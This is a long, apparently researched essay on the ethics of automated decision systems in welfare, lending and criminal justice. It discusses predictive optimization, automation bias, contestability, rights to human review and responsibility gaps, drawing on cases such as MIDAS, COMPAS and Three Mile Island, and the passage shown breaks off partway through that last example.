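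The ripple effect trap concerns how the score changes the agency. Before the agency adopted it, investigators visiting claimants may also have found people who were entitled to more money. The score ranks only suspected fraud, so investigators stop looking for underpayments, especially if managers set a target for closing flagged cases. Selbst and colleagues see the same risk in criminal sentencing, where a score that measures danger to the public favours incapacitation (locking people up so they can't reoffend), which is only one of at least seven recognised purposes of punishment.

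Finally, the solutionism trap is to overlook remedies that need no new technology. If most overpayments come from a form that confuses weekly with monthly income, the agency should fix the form. A team hired to build a score will compare versions of the score, but is unlikely to compare them with a better form.

Selbst and colleagues drew these traps from older studies of technology and did not measure how often designers fall into them. Every model leaves something out, so after a failure a critic can always find a trap behind it. But they accept that nobody can model a whole society, and ask designers only to include at least one social element, such as how judges respond to the score.

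### The traps in two real projects

In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish harmful omissions from ordinary ones. They accept that offices need to simplify as much as programmers do. They call a simplification a "misabstraction" when it leaves out something critical and this causes trouble once the design returns to the setting where people will use it. They look for such omissions in the algorithm, its daily operation, the organisation and the surrounding rules.

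De Troya and colleagues applied this approach to a tender from UWV, the Dutch public employment service, for software to match jobseekers with vacancies. The tender promised better results but set no measure of quality and no minimum standard. Caseworkers could send feedback on the matches, but nothing clearly required the software to show them why it had made a match. The tender gave jobseekers no way to complain, and it cited data protection law but not discrimination law. The researchers found these problems before anyone had built the system, which answers the charge that critics see problems only in hindsight, but also means they have no harm to report. UWV may already have had a complaints desk, and discrimination law applies to it whether or not the tender mentions it.

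*Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes a researcher's five months with a team that was introducing software to prevent falls among older people in an English local authority, after decades of cuts to social care budgets. The software searched care workers' notes and estimated whether a fall risk would appear in a person's notes in the next nine months. Call-centre staff without clinical training then phoned people with high scores and allocated them to services such as exercise classes.

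Mentions in the notes are an imperfect measure of falls, so an unsteady person whose care worker writes very little could easily get a low score. Only the technology company could see how the text-reading component worked. Team members often reminded one another that the software did not decide what care anyone received, because that was decided on the phone. A colleague who dealt with privacy thought that passing names to the call centre was already a decision. The colleague had a point, because someone with a low score would get no call from the programme, and a reviewer who checked only the flagged names would never come across that person. Psychologists would recognise this as an omission error, though the workflow produces it before any individual could make a careless mistake.

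### Software that does not work

The traps mostly concern software that works as intended in the laboratory. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that much of the software agencies buy does not work even there. They call the common belief that it works the functionality assumption, and they fault critics for sharing it with salespeople. People who debate whether a fraud score is fair or explainable, for example, tend not to ask whether it detects fraud.

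"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" examines 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021, drawn from a database that journalists maintain, and sorts the failures into four groups. The first is attempts at impossible tasks, such as reading criminality from a face. The second is bad engineering. The third is failure in use, as when police in Las Vegas ran facial recognition on unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's searches. The fourth is false or misleading claims by sellers.

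Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, filed for bankruptcy and waited two years for the state to clear the charge. In Idaho, a formula set the limits on state-funded help for people with developmental disabilities. The state called the formula a trade secret until a court ordered its release. It then emerged that the developers had thrown out two-thirds of their records because of errors. Officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. Weizenbaum had described this situation in 1972.

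Institutions can over-rely on a system too. The British Home Office used voice recognition results from a testing company, ETS, to find foreign students who had sent someone else to take their English test. Of 58,459 British tests, ETS put 97 percent under suspicion and classed 58 percent as invalid. Such a high rate of suspicion should have raised doubts about the method, but the Home Office had no expertise to check it and began cancelling visas. About 12,500 people appealed, and 3,600 won.

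Raji and colleagues chose these incidents because something had failed, so the collection cannot show what share of systems fail. It does support their advice to check first whether a system works. That is usually easier to measure than whether the system is just, and a fraud score that finds no fraud has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

That test is harder to apply to a product with no single purpose. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the taxonomy for general-purpose AI and linked such failures to over-reliance, but noted that it is hard to say definitively whether these systems work. Language models have improved so much since 2022 that the failures Raji and colleagues described are poor evidence about current models. A city that wants to summarise benefit files with a language model still has to test the model on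 its own files.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues criticize a narrower practice, which they call "predictive optimization." It means using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A college that admits applicants based on their predicted first-year grades is doing this, but one that admits everyone above a fixed test score, or trains a model to imitate its past admissions officers, is not. The fraud score qualifies if it predicts who will misreport income next year, but it fits less well if it estimates whether a claim already on file is false.

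Developers sell such systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues list seven flaws that they think undercut these claims and are hard to fix with better engineering.

| Flaw | An example from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail for people with a high predicted risk of reoffending can make them more likely to reoffend |
| The system predicts a stand-in for what matters | Optum's ImpactPro used healthcare costs as a measure of medical need |
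| Training data differ from the people it meets in use | Upstart, a lender, has repayment data only on people who received loans |
| Individual futures are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Accuracy differs between groups | Oregon dropped a child-welfare tool after critics alleged racial bias in a similar one |
| Real ways to contest decisions cost time and money | Defendants could not correct wrong criminal records that COMPAS used |
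| People adapt to the system | A proposed kidney-allocation score gave patients a reason to neglect their kidneys |

To test the list of seven flaws, they applied it to eight systems in use and reported evidence for every flaw in every system. They mark 22 of the 56 combinations as resting on concrete evidence and 34 on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for Velogica, a life insurance product. They attribute many of the gaps to companies' secrecy, which may well be right, but secrecy is not evidence that a product fails. Their case is strong against COMPAS and against the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment, but on Velogica they mostly raise good questions.

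Several of the flaws are also not peculiar to machine learning. Caseworkers use stand-ins for need, and people adapt to any published income threshold.

In the February 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues concluded that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the version published in 2024, they wrote that its problems "cause it to fail on its own terms". The draft's stronger wording would still allow a system if its developers and deployers justified it before use. At present, campaigners have to prove harm afterwards. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing predictive optimization with simpler models, published categories and partial lotteries, which choose at random among people who meet a minimum standard. A welfare agency could similarly check a random sample of claims. It would catch less fraud per check than if it used a good score to select claims, but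 it would learn how common fraud is, which it cannot learn by investigating only the people it already suspects.

### Eubanks and the burden on poor people

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks examines who has to live with these systems through three American programmes, the best known of which is Indiana's attempt to automate welfare applications. The state replaced local caseworkers with online forms and call centres, and treated missing or late paperwork as a failure to cooperate. Raji and colleagues, drawing on the book, report that the governor kept the system, which came with a $1.4 billion contract, while denials of applications rose by 54 percent.

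The rise in denials does not by itself show how many were wrong. Eubanks mainly argues that the new system moved work and risk from the agency to the applicant. Before, a caseworker who knew the family might have phoned when a document went missing. Under the new system, the family had to discover the problem, reach a stranger at a call centre and prove that it had sent the document, while going without benefits.

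Indiana's software applied hand-written rules and made no predictions, so Wang and colleagues place it outside their category. A law aimed only at predictive systems would not have covered it.

Eubanks also wrote about the Allegheny tool, where the two critiques overlap. The tool was trained on records of public services, which include families who get therapy through a public programme but not those who pay for it privately. Poorer parents therefore come under closer scrutiny even if the model processes every record correctly.

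Ji extends this criticism to research on oversight, which focuses more on the professional who uses the system than on the person it affects. Disadvantaged people have less room for error, fewer advisers they trust and more to lose from a mistake. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) similarly objects that outcome measures hide the conditions behind them, and reports calls from the humanities for "ethical refusal", which means asking whether anyone should build a given system at all. However, if the city turns down the fraud score, its investigators will go on choosing whom to suspect by methods that nobody has tested either.

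### Are the humans any better?

Defenders of these systems argue that human decisions are also mistaken and biased, and are harder to audit because nobody can test how a judge would have decided the same case with one fact changed. In a paper on criminal justice for the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Mullainathan and a co-author observe that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge is inconsistent from day to day.

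The best evidence comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail by Mullainathan, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. It covered about 758,000 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges decided who could go home before trial, and by law they were to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from information such as the charge and the defendant's record.

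They had no data on whether jailed defendants would have come back to court if released. To work around this, they relied on similar cases reaching strict and lenient judges more or less by chance. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the model to select which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of the strict judges, and compared the results with the strict judges' own.

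They estimated that, across the city, the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing failures to appear. It could also achieve gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. Judges had released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. A second model, which predicted what the judges would usually do, also outperformed the judges, so their departures from their usual practice in particular cases were, on average, noise.

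Arguments against automated decisions that rest only on the limits of prediction have a serious problem, because a weak predictor can still do better than an inconsistent judge. This holds even if COMPAS is no better than a formula with two inputs and individual futures are mostly unpredictable.

The study provides much less evidence about systems in use. It simulated outcomes with the model making the final decision, whereas judges with a real score can ignore it or follow it selectively. Leaving out the judge's response is another example of the framing trap, and the experiments on over-reliance suggest that a reviewer's response can remove much of the benefit. The researchers also built their model from New York's own records, so the result does not carry over to a product that a county buys off the shelf.

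A deeper disagreement is over whether a prediction is enough to decide bail. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued in earlier work that some decisions need only a prediction, such as whether to take an umbrella, since carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not met a social problem like this. A court can help defendants get to their hearings, and some defendants are high-risk only if it doesn't. The simulation compared the model with judges in choosing between jail and release, but it compared neither with a programme of help, which might have prevented more missed hearings than both.

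The two camps have since moved somewhat closer. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue for treating the introduction of an automated decision system as a policy intervention, and for studying the final decisions and their effects as well as the predictions. Their co-authors include Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, who wrote the case against predictive optimization. The city could give the fraud score to half of its offices, chosen at random, and compare the two halves on wrongly stopped payments, missed fraud and the weeks it takes to correct a mistake. The offices without the score would provide the human baseline that its defenders ask for, and the other offices would show how investigators use it.

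## Is a machine decision objectionable even when it is accurate?

Most complaints about automated decision systems concern their mistakes, and a more accurate system would resolve them. Some objections would remain even if the system were right. To test these objections, suppose a city fund lends money to small businesses. Its software gives a high risk score to a courier who works for several delivery platforms, and a loan officer refuses the loan. Suppose also that the courier would have defaulted, so the refusal is correct.

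The officer resembles one whom Jovchevski and colleagues describe. He sees that the courier's income is uneven but legitimate, and he tentatively thinks she will repay. He knows that the software was trained on data with too few gig workers, but he follows its advice to refuse her because it has generally worked well for him. Jovchevski and colleagues call such an officer biased if the refusal proves incorrect. In this case it proves correct, so he has not over-relied on the software, but he or the city may still have done something wrong.

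### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when a person follows the system without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias when the person has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. Evidence is accessible only if someone with the expertise the job requires could realistically find it and recognise the conflict, so a bank record that takes two days to retrieve would not count.

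They treat the weak form of the objection as a charge of negligence. An officer who never opens the courier's file means no harm, but he takes less care than his job requires and exposes applicants to avoidable risk. This objection applies even when the refusal is correct, just as a driver who runs a red light does wrong even when the road is empty. But it depends on the risk of error. If opening the files made officers' decisions worse on balance, as it can with a very accurate system, leaving the files closed would hardly be careless.

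The strong form involves what they call epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own only because of its source. They argue that this can undermine the officer's autonomy. Their first argument draws on a common philosophical view that people do not act autonomously if they act on beliefs they could easily recognise as incompatible. For example, a radiologist might see a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient with a long smoking history. The radiologist knows that both are warning signs and judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the software classifies it as benign.

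Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument does not cover people who are unsure of their own judgment and trust the software more, so it does not count against the loan officer. This exception is probably broader than they allow. Even a confident radiologist can believe, without contradiction, that a nodule looks dangerous and that software with a better record than radiologists is probably right to disagree.

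Autonomy also requires the ability to revise one's beliefs. An officer who sees the software fail repeatedly and still trusts it as much as before does not seem to be using that ability. But one error is no reason to abandon a system that is usually better than its user, so only a pattern of behaviour, not a single correct refusal, could show that an officer is failing to revise their beliefs.

Their third argument uses a more demanding idea of autonomy, which also requires people to see themselves as entitled to decide. An employer can weaken this attitude by making officers write a long justification whenever they disagree with the software, and nothing when they agree. The officers will then come to treat its answer as the default. This argument is plausible whether or not the software is accurate, but it is mainly a complaint on the officer's behalf and does not explain what anyone owes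 the courier.

Jovchevski and colleagues approach this question through the debate about autonomous weapons. Critics of these weapons argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone disregards human dignity, because the machine cannot appreciate the worth of a life. Having a human merely approve the machine's choice does not solve this problem. Someone who makes a high-stakes decision has a duty to justify it with reasons about the case, such as a loan applicant's debts and income, whereas a loan officer who defers to software can say only that it is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues consider a mistake made through such deference more troubling than the same mistake made by a system openly given the authority to decide.

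However, people often defer to experts and instruments without wronging anyone. A doctor who treats anaemia on the strength of a blood test usually cannot check the laboratory's chemistry, and trusts the result because the test is reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at something they cannot check in a reasonable time. "It is usually right" is therefore sometimes a good reason. But the doctor still chooses the treatment, and the officer could similarly accept the software's estimate of the risk while deciding whether the city should take that risk.

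This officer falls short even by the doctor's standard. A doctor who knows that a test is unreliable in pregnancy should not rely on it for a pregnant patient, and the officer knew that the software had been trained on data from too few gig workers. His decision was correct, but he based it on a result he had reason to distrust. If the fund had tested the software thoroughly on couriers, the objection would be much weaker.

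### Individual justice

In *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, Binns (2018) recalls an experiment on how people judge automated decisions. One participant thought it unfair to refuse a man a loan by comparing him with earlier borrowers, because "He isn't the same person". Binns points out that even if everyone else with the same features defaulted, the next person might not.

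A model can be accurate about a group and still be wrong about some of its members, just as a well-calibrated fraud score blocks some honest card payments. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who has never missed a payment. An electricity company's model still places her among customers who are more likely to leave debts unpaid.

The courier would have defaulted, so she cannot make Alice's complaint. She would have to appeal to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can meaningfully achieve this. On that view, the fund wronged the courier even though its prediction was correct, because it judged her by what other people had done.

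The legal scholar Frederick Schauer answers that even decisions that seem to consider the individual are based on generalisations, according to *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017). An officer who reads the courier's bank statements still has to draw on what usually happens to people with similar accounts. Society also accepts many crude generalisations. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) mentions landlords who refuse all tenants with pets, which the law allows although many pets do no damage.

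If Schauer is right, the remedy for a crude generalisation is a finer one, which usually requires more data. Binns objects that the data may not exist, because lenders have few repayment records for people with low scores. A human officer lacks those records too, but can ask the courier about her plans and learn, for example, that she starts a salaried job next month. Individual justice seems most defensible as a duty to look for such evidence, and software could do some of that work.

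A related view is that predictions fail to treat people as agents who can deliberate and choose. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) objects that this view cannot explain why some predictions of individual behaviour seem worse than others, since they all bypass deliberation.

Evidence about the individual matters more when the decision assigns blame. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, illustrates this with a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who sees a blue screen has evidence that depends on what the screen was showing, while the owner, who is out, knows only the odds. Odds are good enough for a prediction, but they do not depend on what a particular person did. If an agency accuses claimants of fraud because nine in ten people with similar records committed it, a claimant could not have avoided the accusation by being honest.

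Huq treats this mainly as a loss of deterrence, which concerns the state more than the accused. That seems too narrow, because claimants also have an interest in whether honesty protects them. The courier who was refused a loan was not accused of anything, so she has only a weak complaint on grounds of individual justice. But a fraud finding that rests on the odds alone is objectionable even when it is true.

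Human judgment also has drawbacks. Binns notes that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that officials may apply their judgment unevenly. If an officer takes time over applicants who remind him of himself and follows the score for everyone else, he gives people like himself an unfair advantage.

### Reasons from someone who can be moved

Perhaps the city owes the courier reasons, given by someone who could be persuaded by hers. In an article that Huq quotes, Schauer describes giving reasons as a way to show respect and open a conversation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also draws on Schauer to argue that giving reasons disciplines officials and makes review possible. These points apply even when the decision is correct. If the courier's income fell because she spent three months caring for her father, an officer who hears this and still refuses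 has treated her better than one who never asked.

Huq replies that public bodies often act without giving reasons, as the US Supreme Court does when it declines to hear a case. He also argues that software has reasons behind it, since its designers had reasons for choosing its purpose and data. He adds that human minds are opaque too, and that an applicant may find it more humiliating to have an official scrutinize their failings than to deal with an impersonal program.

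Huq also points out that new reasons are irrelevant when the law lists in advance the facts that count. If the fund may not lend to anyone with an unpaid tax bill, and the courier has one, her father's illness makes no difference. This is a good answer for fixed rules, but if the officer has to judge whether she can repay, her explanation matters. Huq expects repeated use to turn many such standards into fixed rules, which may be true of common situations but is less convincing for unusual ones.

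A language model can now read the courier's letter and change its recommendation, so being open to reasons no longer separates people from software as clearly as it did in 2020. The remaining difference is that a person can answer for the decision, but a signature does not guarantee that the signer can. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for software to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would sign or revise each ruling, and the state's employment department would investigate any disagreement. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee could hardly weigh the evidence in that time, yet the claimant would receive reasons with the referee's name under them. Even a correct ruling would then mislead the claimant about who had considered the case.

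### The case for contestability

Contestability lets the courier challenge the refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) quotes a definition in which contestability protects people from fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate or unjust decisions by keeping human intervention possible. Only fallibility concerns error, so the courier could accept that the prediction is accurate and still argue that the fund had no right to use her location data, or that a public fund should not select businesses by default risk.

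*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates contestability from recourse. People who contest a decision think it was incorrect, while people who seek recourse accept that it was correct and want to know what would change it, such as paying off a credit card. The courier has a claim to a hearing even though the refusal was correct and her challenge to the facts will fail, because she cannot know it was correct until she has seen the data and had a chance to question them. This part of the argument depends on the possibility of error, so it would lose its force against a lender known never to make mistakes. Ji adds that recourse begins only after someone has set the goal, so advice on raising a credit score does not help anyone question the use of credit scores.

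*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to system-wide regulation. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes contestation as "a credible second look" and asks whether the person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy. A right to contest demands less than a human decision in every case, because the software could decide first and a person would step in only when someone objected.

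### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Many governments have endorsed, at least on paper, giving human reviewers the final say over important automated decisions, such as eligibility for a home loan. *The right to human decision* reports that they include the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States. Shany (2023) examines whether a right to such review fits the pattern by which earlier claims became international human rights.

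Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, opposes a general right of this kind. The argument concerns state decisions, so it applies to the city fund but not directly to a private bank. Huq considers a hard case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. Nobody found the error until one conscientious person looked into it.

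Huq replies that a single case of a reviewer correcting a machine's error is a poor guide, because human reviewers also overturn correct decisions. In two studies, probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made its predictions less accurate overall. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew, almost doubling in some places, though Huq acknowledges that different sentences are not necessarily wrong. In 2020 Huq also saw no strong evidence that people defer too much to machine-learning systems. Experiments have since provided some, but they mostly support Huq's case, because a reviewer who defers to a system doesn't protect people from its errors.

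Limiting review to people who appeal may not solve the problem. Suppose the fund refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Of these applicants, 60 of the wrongly refused and 140 of the correctly refused appeal. If the officer reverses 70 percent of the wrong refusals and 20 percent of the correct ones, the fund makes 42 good loans and 28 bad ones. If only 20 of the wrongly refused appeal, it makes 14 good loans and still 28 bad ones. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case.

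The people harmed by a worse decision are often hard to identify. If the officer takes pity on the courier and she defaults, the fund has less money to lend to a business that would have repaid. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose which pipes to check found defective ones at a far lower rate. Some households presumably waited longer for new pipes as a result, but they had no official refusal to appeal.

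Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, which would require sound training data, good performance, and respect for due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* presents this as a demand for better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object that people who defend machine decisions by pointing to human failings overlook the special emotional and moral considerations in decisions about people. Huq partly agrees, and would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element. That exception could be large, because even if predicting whether the courier will default is purely empirical, deciding how much risk a public fund should accept to help people like her involves ethics.

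Huq's evidence counts against giving everyone a human decision. It counts much less against offering human review to people who can point to a specific mistake in their own file, because checking whether a record belongs to the right Catherine Taylor is quick and seldom creates a new error. Huq prefers to improve the system through audits. An audit might show that the background check confuses one applicant in a thousand with someone else, but it would not necessarily identify Taylor as one of them.

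## Who is morally responsible when a delegated decision does harm?

The welfare agency wronged the woman whose benefits stopped because its software matched her with a stranger's earnings and a caseworker approved the output. But someone in the agency deserves blame only if they meet the usual conditions of control and knowledge, meaning they could have acted differently and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing.

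Suppose the caseworker never opened the woman's file, and so did not know that the earnings belonged to someone else, though the pay slips were one click away. The caseworker has an excuse if blame requires actual knowledge, but not if it requires only being "in a position to know". The second standard is more plausible, because under the first people could escape blame by not checking, and many participants in the automation bias experiments did not check.

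### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody who meets either condition. He starts with ordinary machines, where the manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for what it does within that specification. If a candle that is working normally burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

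Machines that learn upset this division. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. With a neural network, the programmer sets up a training process and finds out what the network has learned mainly by testing it. If the machine keeps learning in use, the tests go out of date, and the machine has to make some mistakes to improve. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias thinks society cannot do without such machines, because simpler programs cannot do their work, and will therefore face more and more harms for which it cannot fairly hold anyone responsible.

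The argument applies to fewer automated decision systems than one might expect. Indiana's welfare software applied hand-written rules, and a fraud-scoring model that an agency trains once stays the same until someone updates it. An agency can test either kind of system on old cases before using it on new ones.

Matthias also sets a very high bar for how much someone must know to be responsible. In a note, Matthias dismisses statistics about a machine's performance as irrelevant to responsibility, because they do not guarantee that it will avoid errors. But an agency that knows its software wrongly flags 100 of every 1,000 claimants knows that the software will harm people, even if it does not know which ones. That seems enough to make someone responsible for adopting the software, and for how quickly those people can get a mistake corrected.

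A harm that is nobody's fault is not always a problem. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. The worry must therefore be that such cases will become common. Razmetaeva and Satokhina (2022), in *AI-Based Decisions and Disappearance of Law*, fear that responsibility would then be reduced to compensation from a shared insurance fund. The woman would get her money back, but nobody would have to admit responsibility for what happened.

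### Many hands and other barriers

In the 1990s the computer ethics scholar Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, none of which depends on machine learning. She called one of them the problem of many hands. In the woman's case, a clerk mistyped an identity number, a data team merged two records, a company wrote the matching program, a manager decided that a match should stop payments, and the caseworker approved the result. Each can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others.

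A further barrier to accountability is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, which makes programming errors seem like no one's fault. People also use the computer as a scapegoat, as when an official says that "the system" stopped a payment. Finally, software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for what the products do.

The problem of many hands is difficult for moral theory because, when many people contribute to a harm, each contribution may be too small to deserve much blame. The other barriers to assigning responsibility come mostly from bad practice. A developer can fairly call a remaining error bad luck only after testing as carefully as a competent developer would have.

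Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that bureaucracies and companies produced responsibility gaps long before machine learning, though they think opaque software makes them worse. They argue that the "responsibility gap" is four problems. The table applies these four problems to the woman's case.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
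|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | No single person could have foreseen and prevented the false match |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to others | The caseworker cannot tell the woman why the program linked her to a stranger |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A private contractor wrote the matching rules and will not disclose them |
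| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The developers think only about how fast the program runs |

A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. If the software showed why it made each match, the caseworker could explain the decision, but there might still be nobody to blame. Compensation would help the woman without explaining anything to her, and a rich company might treat it as just another cost.

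Public accountability is especially hard to restore. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research showing that digital systems have moved discretion from caseworkers to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who manage the data. Citizens could meet the caseworker, but they rarely learn who the programmers are. A parliamentary committee can summon the head of the agency, but that person may not know how the rules work either.

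### Blaming the choice to deploy

One reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a military commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon, which then unlawfully kills civilians. The commander did not choose those deaths, but is still to blame, because the unpredictability was a reason not to deploy the weapon. They say the same of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about developers, who have less say in such decisions.

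This is a good reply when the choice was careless. The hospitals that adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had independently evaluated it could have asked for evidence first. The reply is less helpful when the choice was sound. Suppose the welfare agency tested its software, found that it made fewer mistakes than the staff, gave reviewers enough time and set up a fast appeals process. If the woman still loses a month's payments, the head of the agency may have done nothing wrong.

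Some philosophers accept this result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that Simpson and Müller compare such harms to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. On this view, nobody is culpable, and society tolerates this as long as it has reduced the overall risk, minimised the risk to each person, and kept the tolerance for failure as low as the technology allows. Software that halves total errors but concentrates the rest on claimants with irregular earnings could fail the second condition.

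Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this standard would leave engineers to decide what counts as safe enough. They point out that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on other doctors' opinions. But a legislature could set the standard after hearing from claimants as well as engineers. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that engineers broadly agree on what reasonable care means in building a bridge, but nobody has yet settled what it means for software whose behaviour depends on its users and on several companies and their data. Until that is settled, an agency can easily claim that it took reasonable care.

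### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another reply is that people can take responsibility for a system even if they do not deserve blame for what it does. Trystan Goetze, on the Blog of the APA, compares developers and users of software to parents. If a child breaks a neighbour's window, the parents should apologise, explain and pay for the repair, even though they did not control the child. Goetze calls this relationship "moral entanglement" and thinks professionals have a similar one with the systems they build or use. On this view, they should explain a system's decisions, apologise for its errors and correct them, and replace any system whose decisions they cannot explain.

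Before its software goes live, an agency could make this duty definite by naming an official to answer for the software's mistakes. The woman would then know whom to write to. This would close the accountability gaps but not the culpability gap, because promising to answer for an error that nobody could have foreseen does not make the official culpable for it. If the agency gives the job to someone too junior to change the software, the promise does little for the woman and could be unfair to the official.

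The philosopher John Danaher has argued that some gaps in responsibility may be welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs someone, and whoever chooses may feel guilty for years. If a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients with equal claims to it, letting a machine choose could spare a doctor that guilt.

This argument applies to few of the decisions in welfare offices. The woman's case had a right answer, which was to keep paying her. Even in the hospital, the argument does not excuse whoever decided how many beds to provide. Tossing a coin would also spare the doctor the choice, so Danaher's point supports relieving people of certain choices more than it supports using software to make them.

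### One caseworker under meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems so that responsibility gaps are less likely to arise. They use an account of "meaningful human control", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. The account sets two conditions, tracking and tracing, which apply to the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules.

Tracking requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. The woman's pay slips show that she did not earn the money. If the caseworker sees only a red flag, the woman's payments stop whatever the pay slips show, and tracking fails. If the caseworker reads the pay slips and can release the payment, the arrangement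 can pass the test, even though the software never reads them.

The difficulty is deciding whose reasons are relevant. Software that stops payments on thin evidence responds very well to a minister's wish to save money. Baum and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp that a system should track reasons that actually count in favour of an action, rather than whatever motivates the people in charge. Under this proposal the minister's wish is not enough, but the agency must first work out what it ought to be doing, and it cannot learn that from tracking.

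Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can and cannot do, knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and is able to fulfil that responsibility. Suppose the programmer knows that the software crudely matches people by surname and date of birth, the caseworker knows that a match stops someone's payments, and neither knows what the other knows. The manager, who allows ten seconds per file, knows neither fact. Tracing fails here, even though the programmer and the caseworker together know everything that matters. The agency could repair this by telling the caseworker how the matching works, allowing time to check the file, and giving the caseworker the power to release a payment.

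This is useful as a guide for designers. It is less useful to someone investigating a harm that has already happened, because a failure of tracing shows only that nobody was in a proper position to take responsibility. The investigator would then naturally ask who could have put someone in that position but did not, which in this case is probably the manager or whoever set the manager's targets.

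### Blame for the person nearest the accident

Nobody may take the blame for the harm, but the blame may also fall on an operator who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to the crumple zone of a car. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

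Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. The backup supply could not get through either, because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

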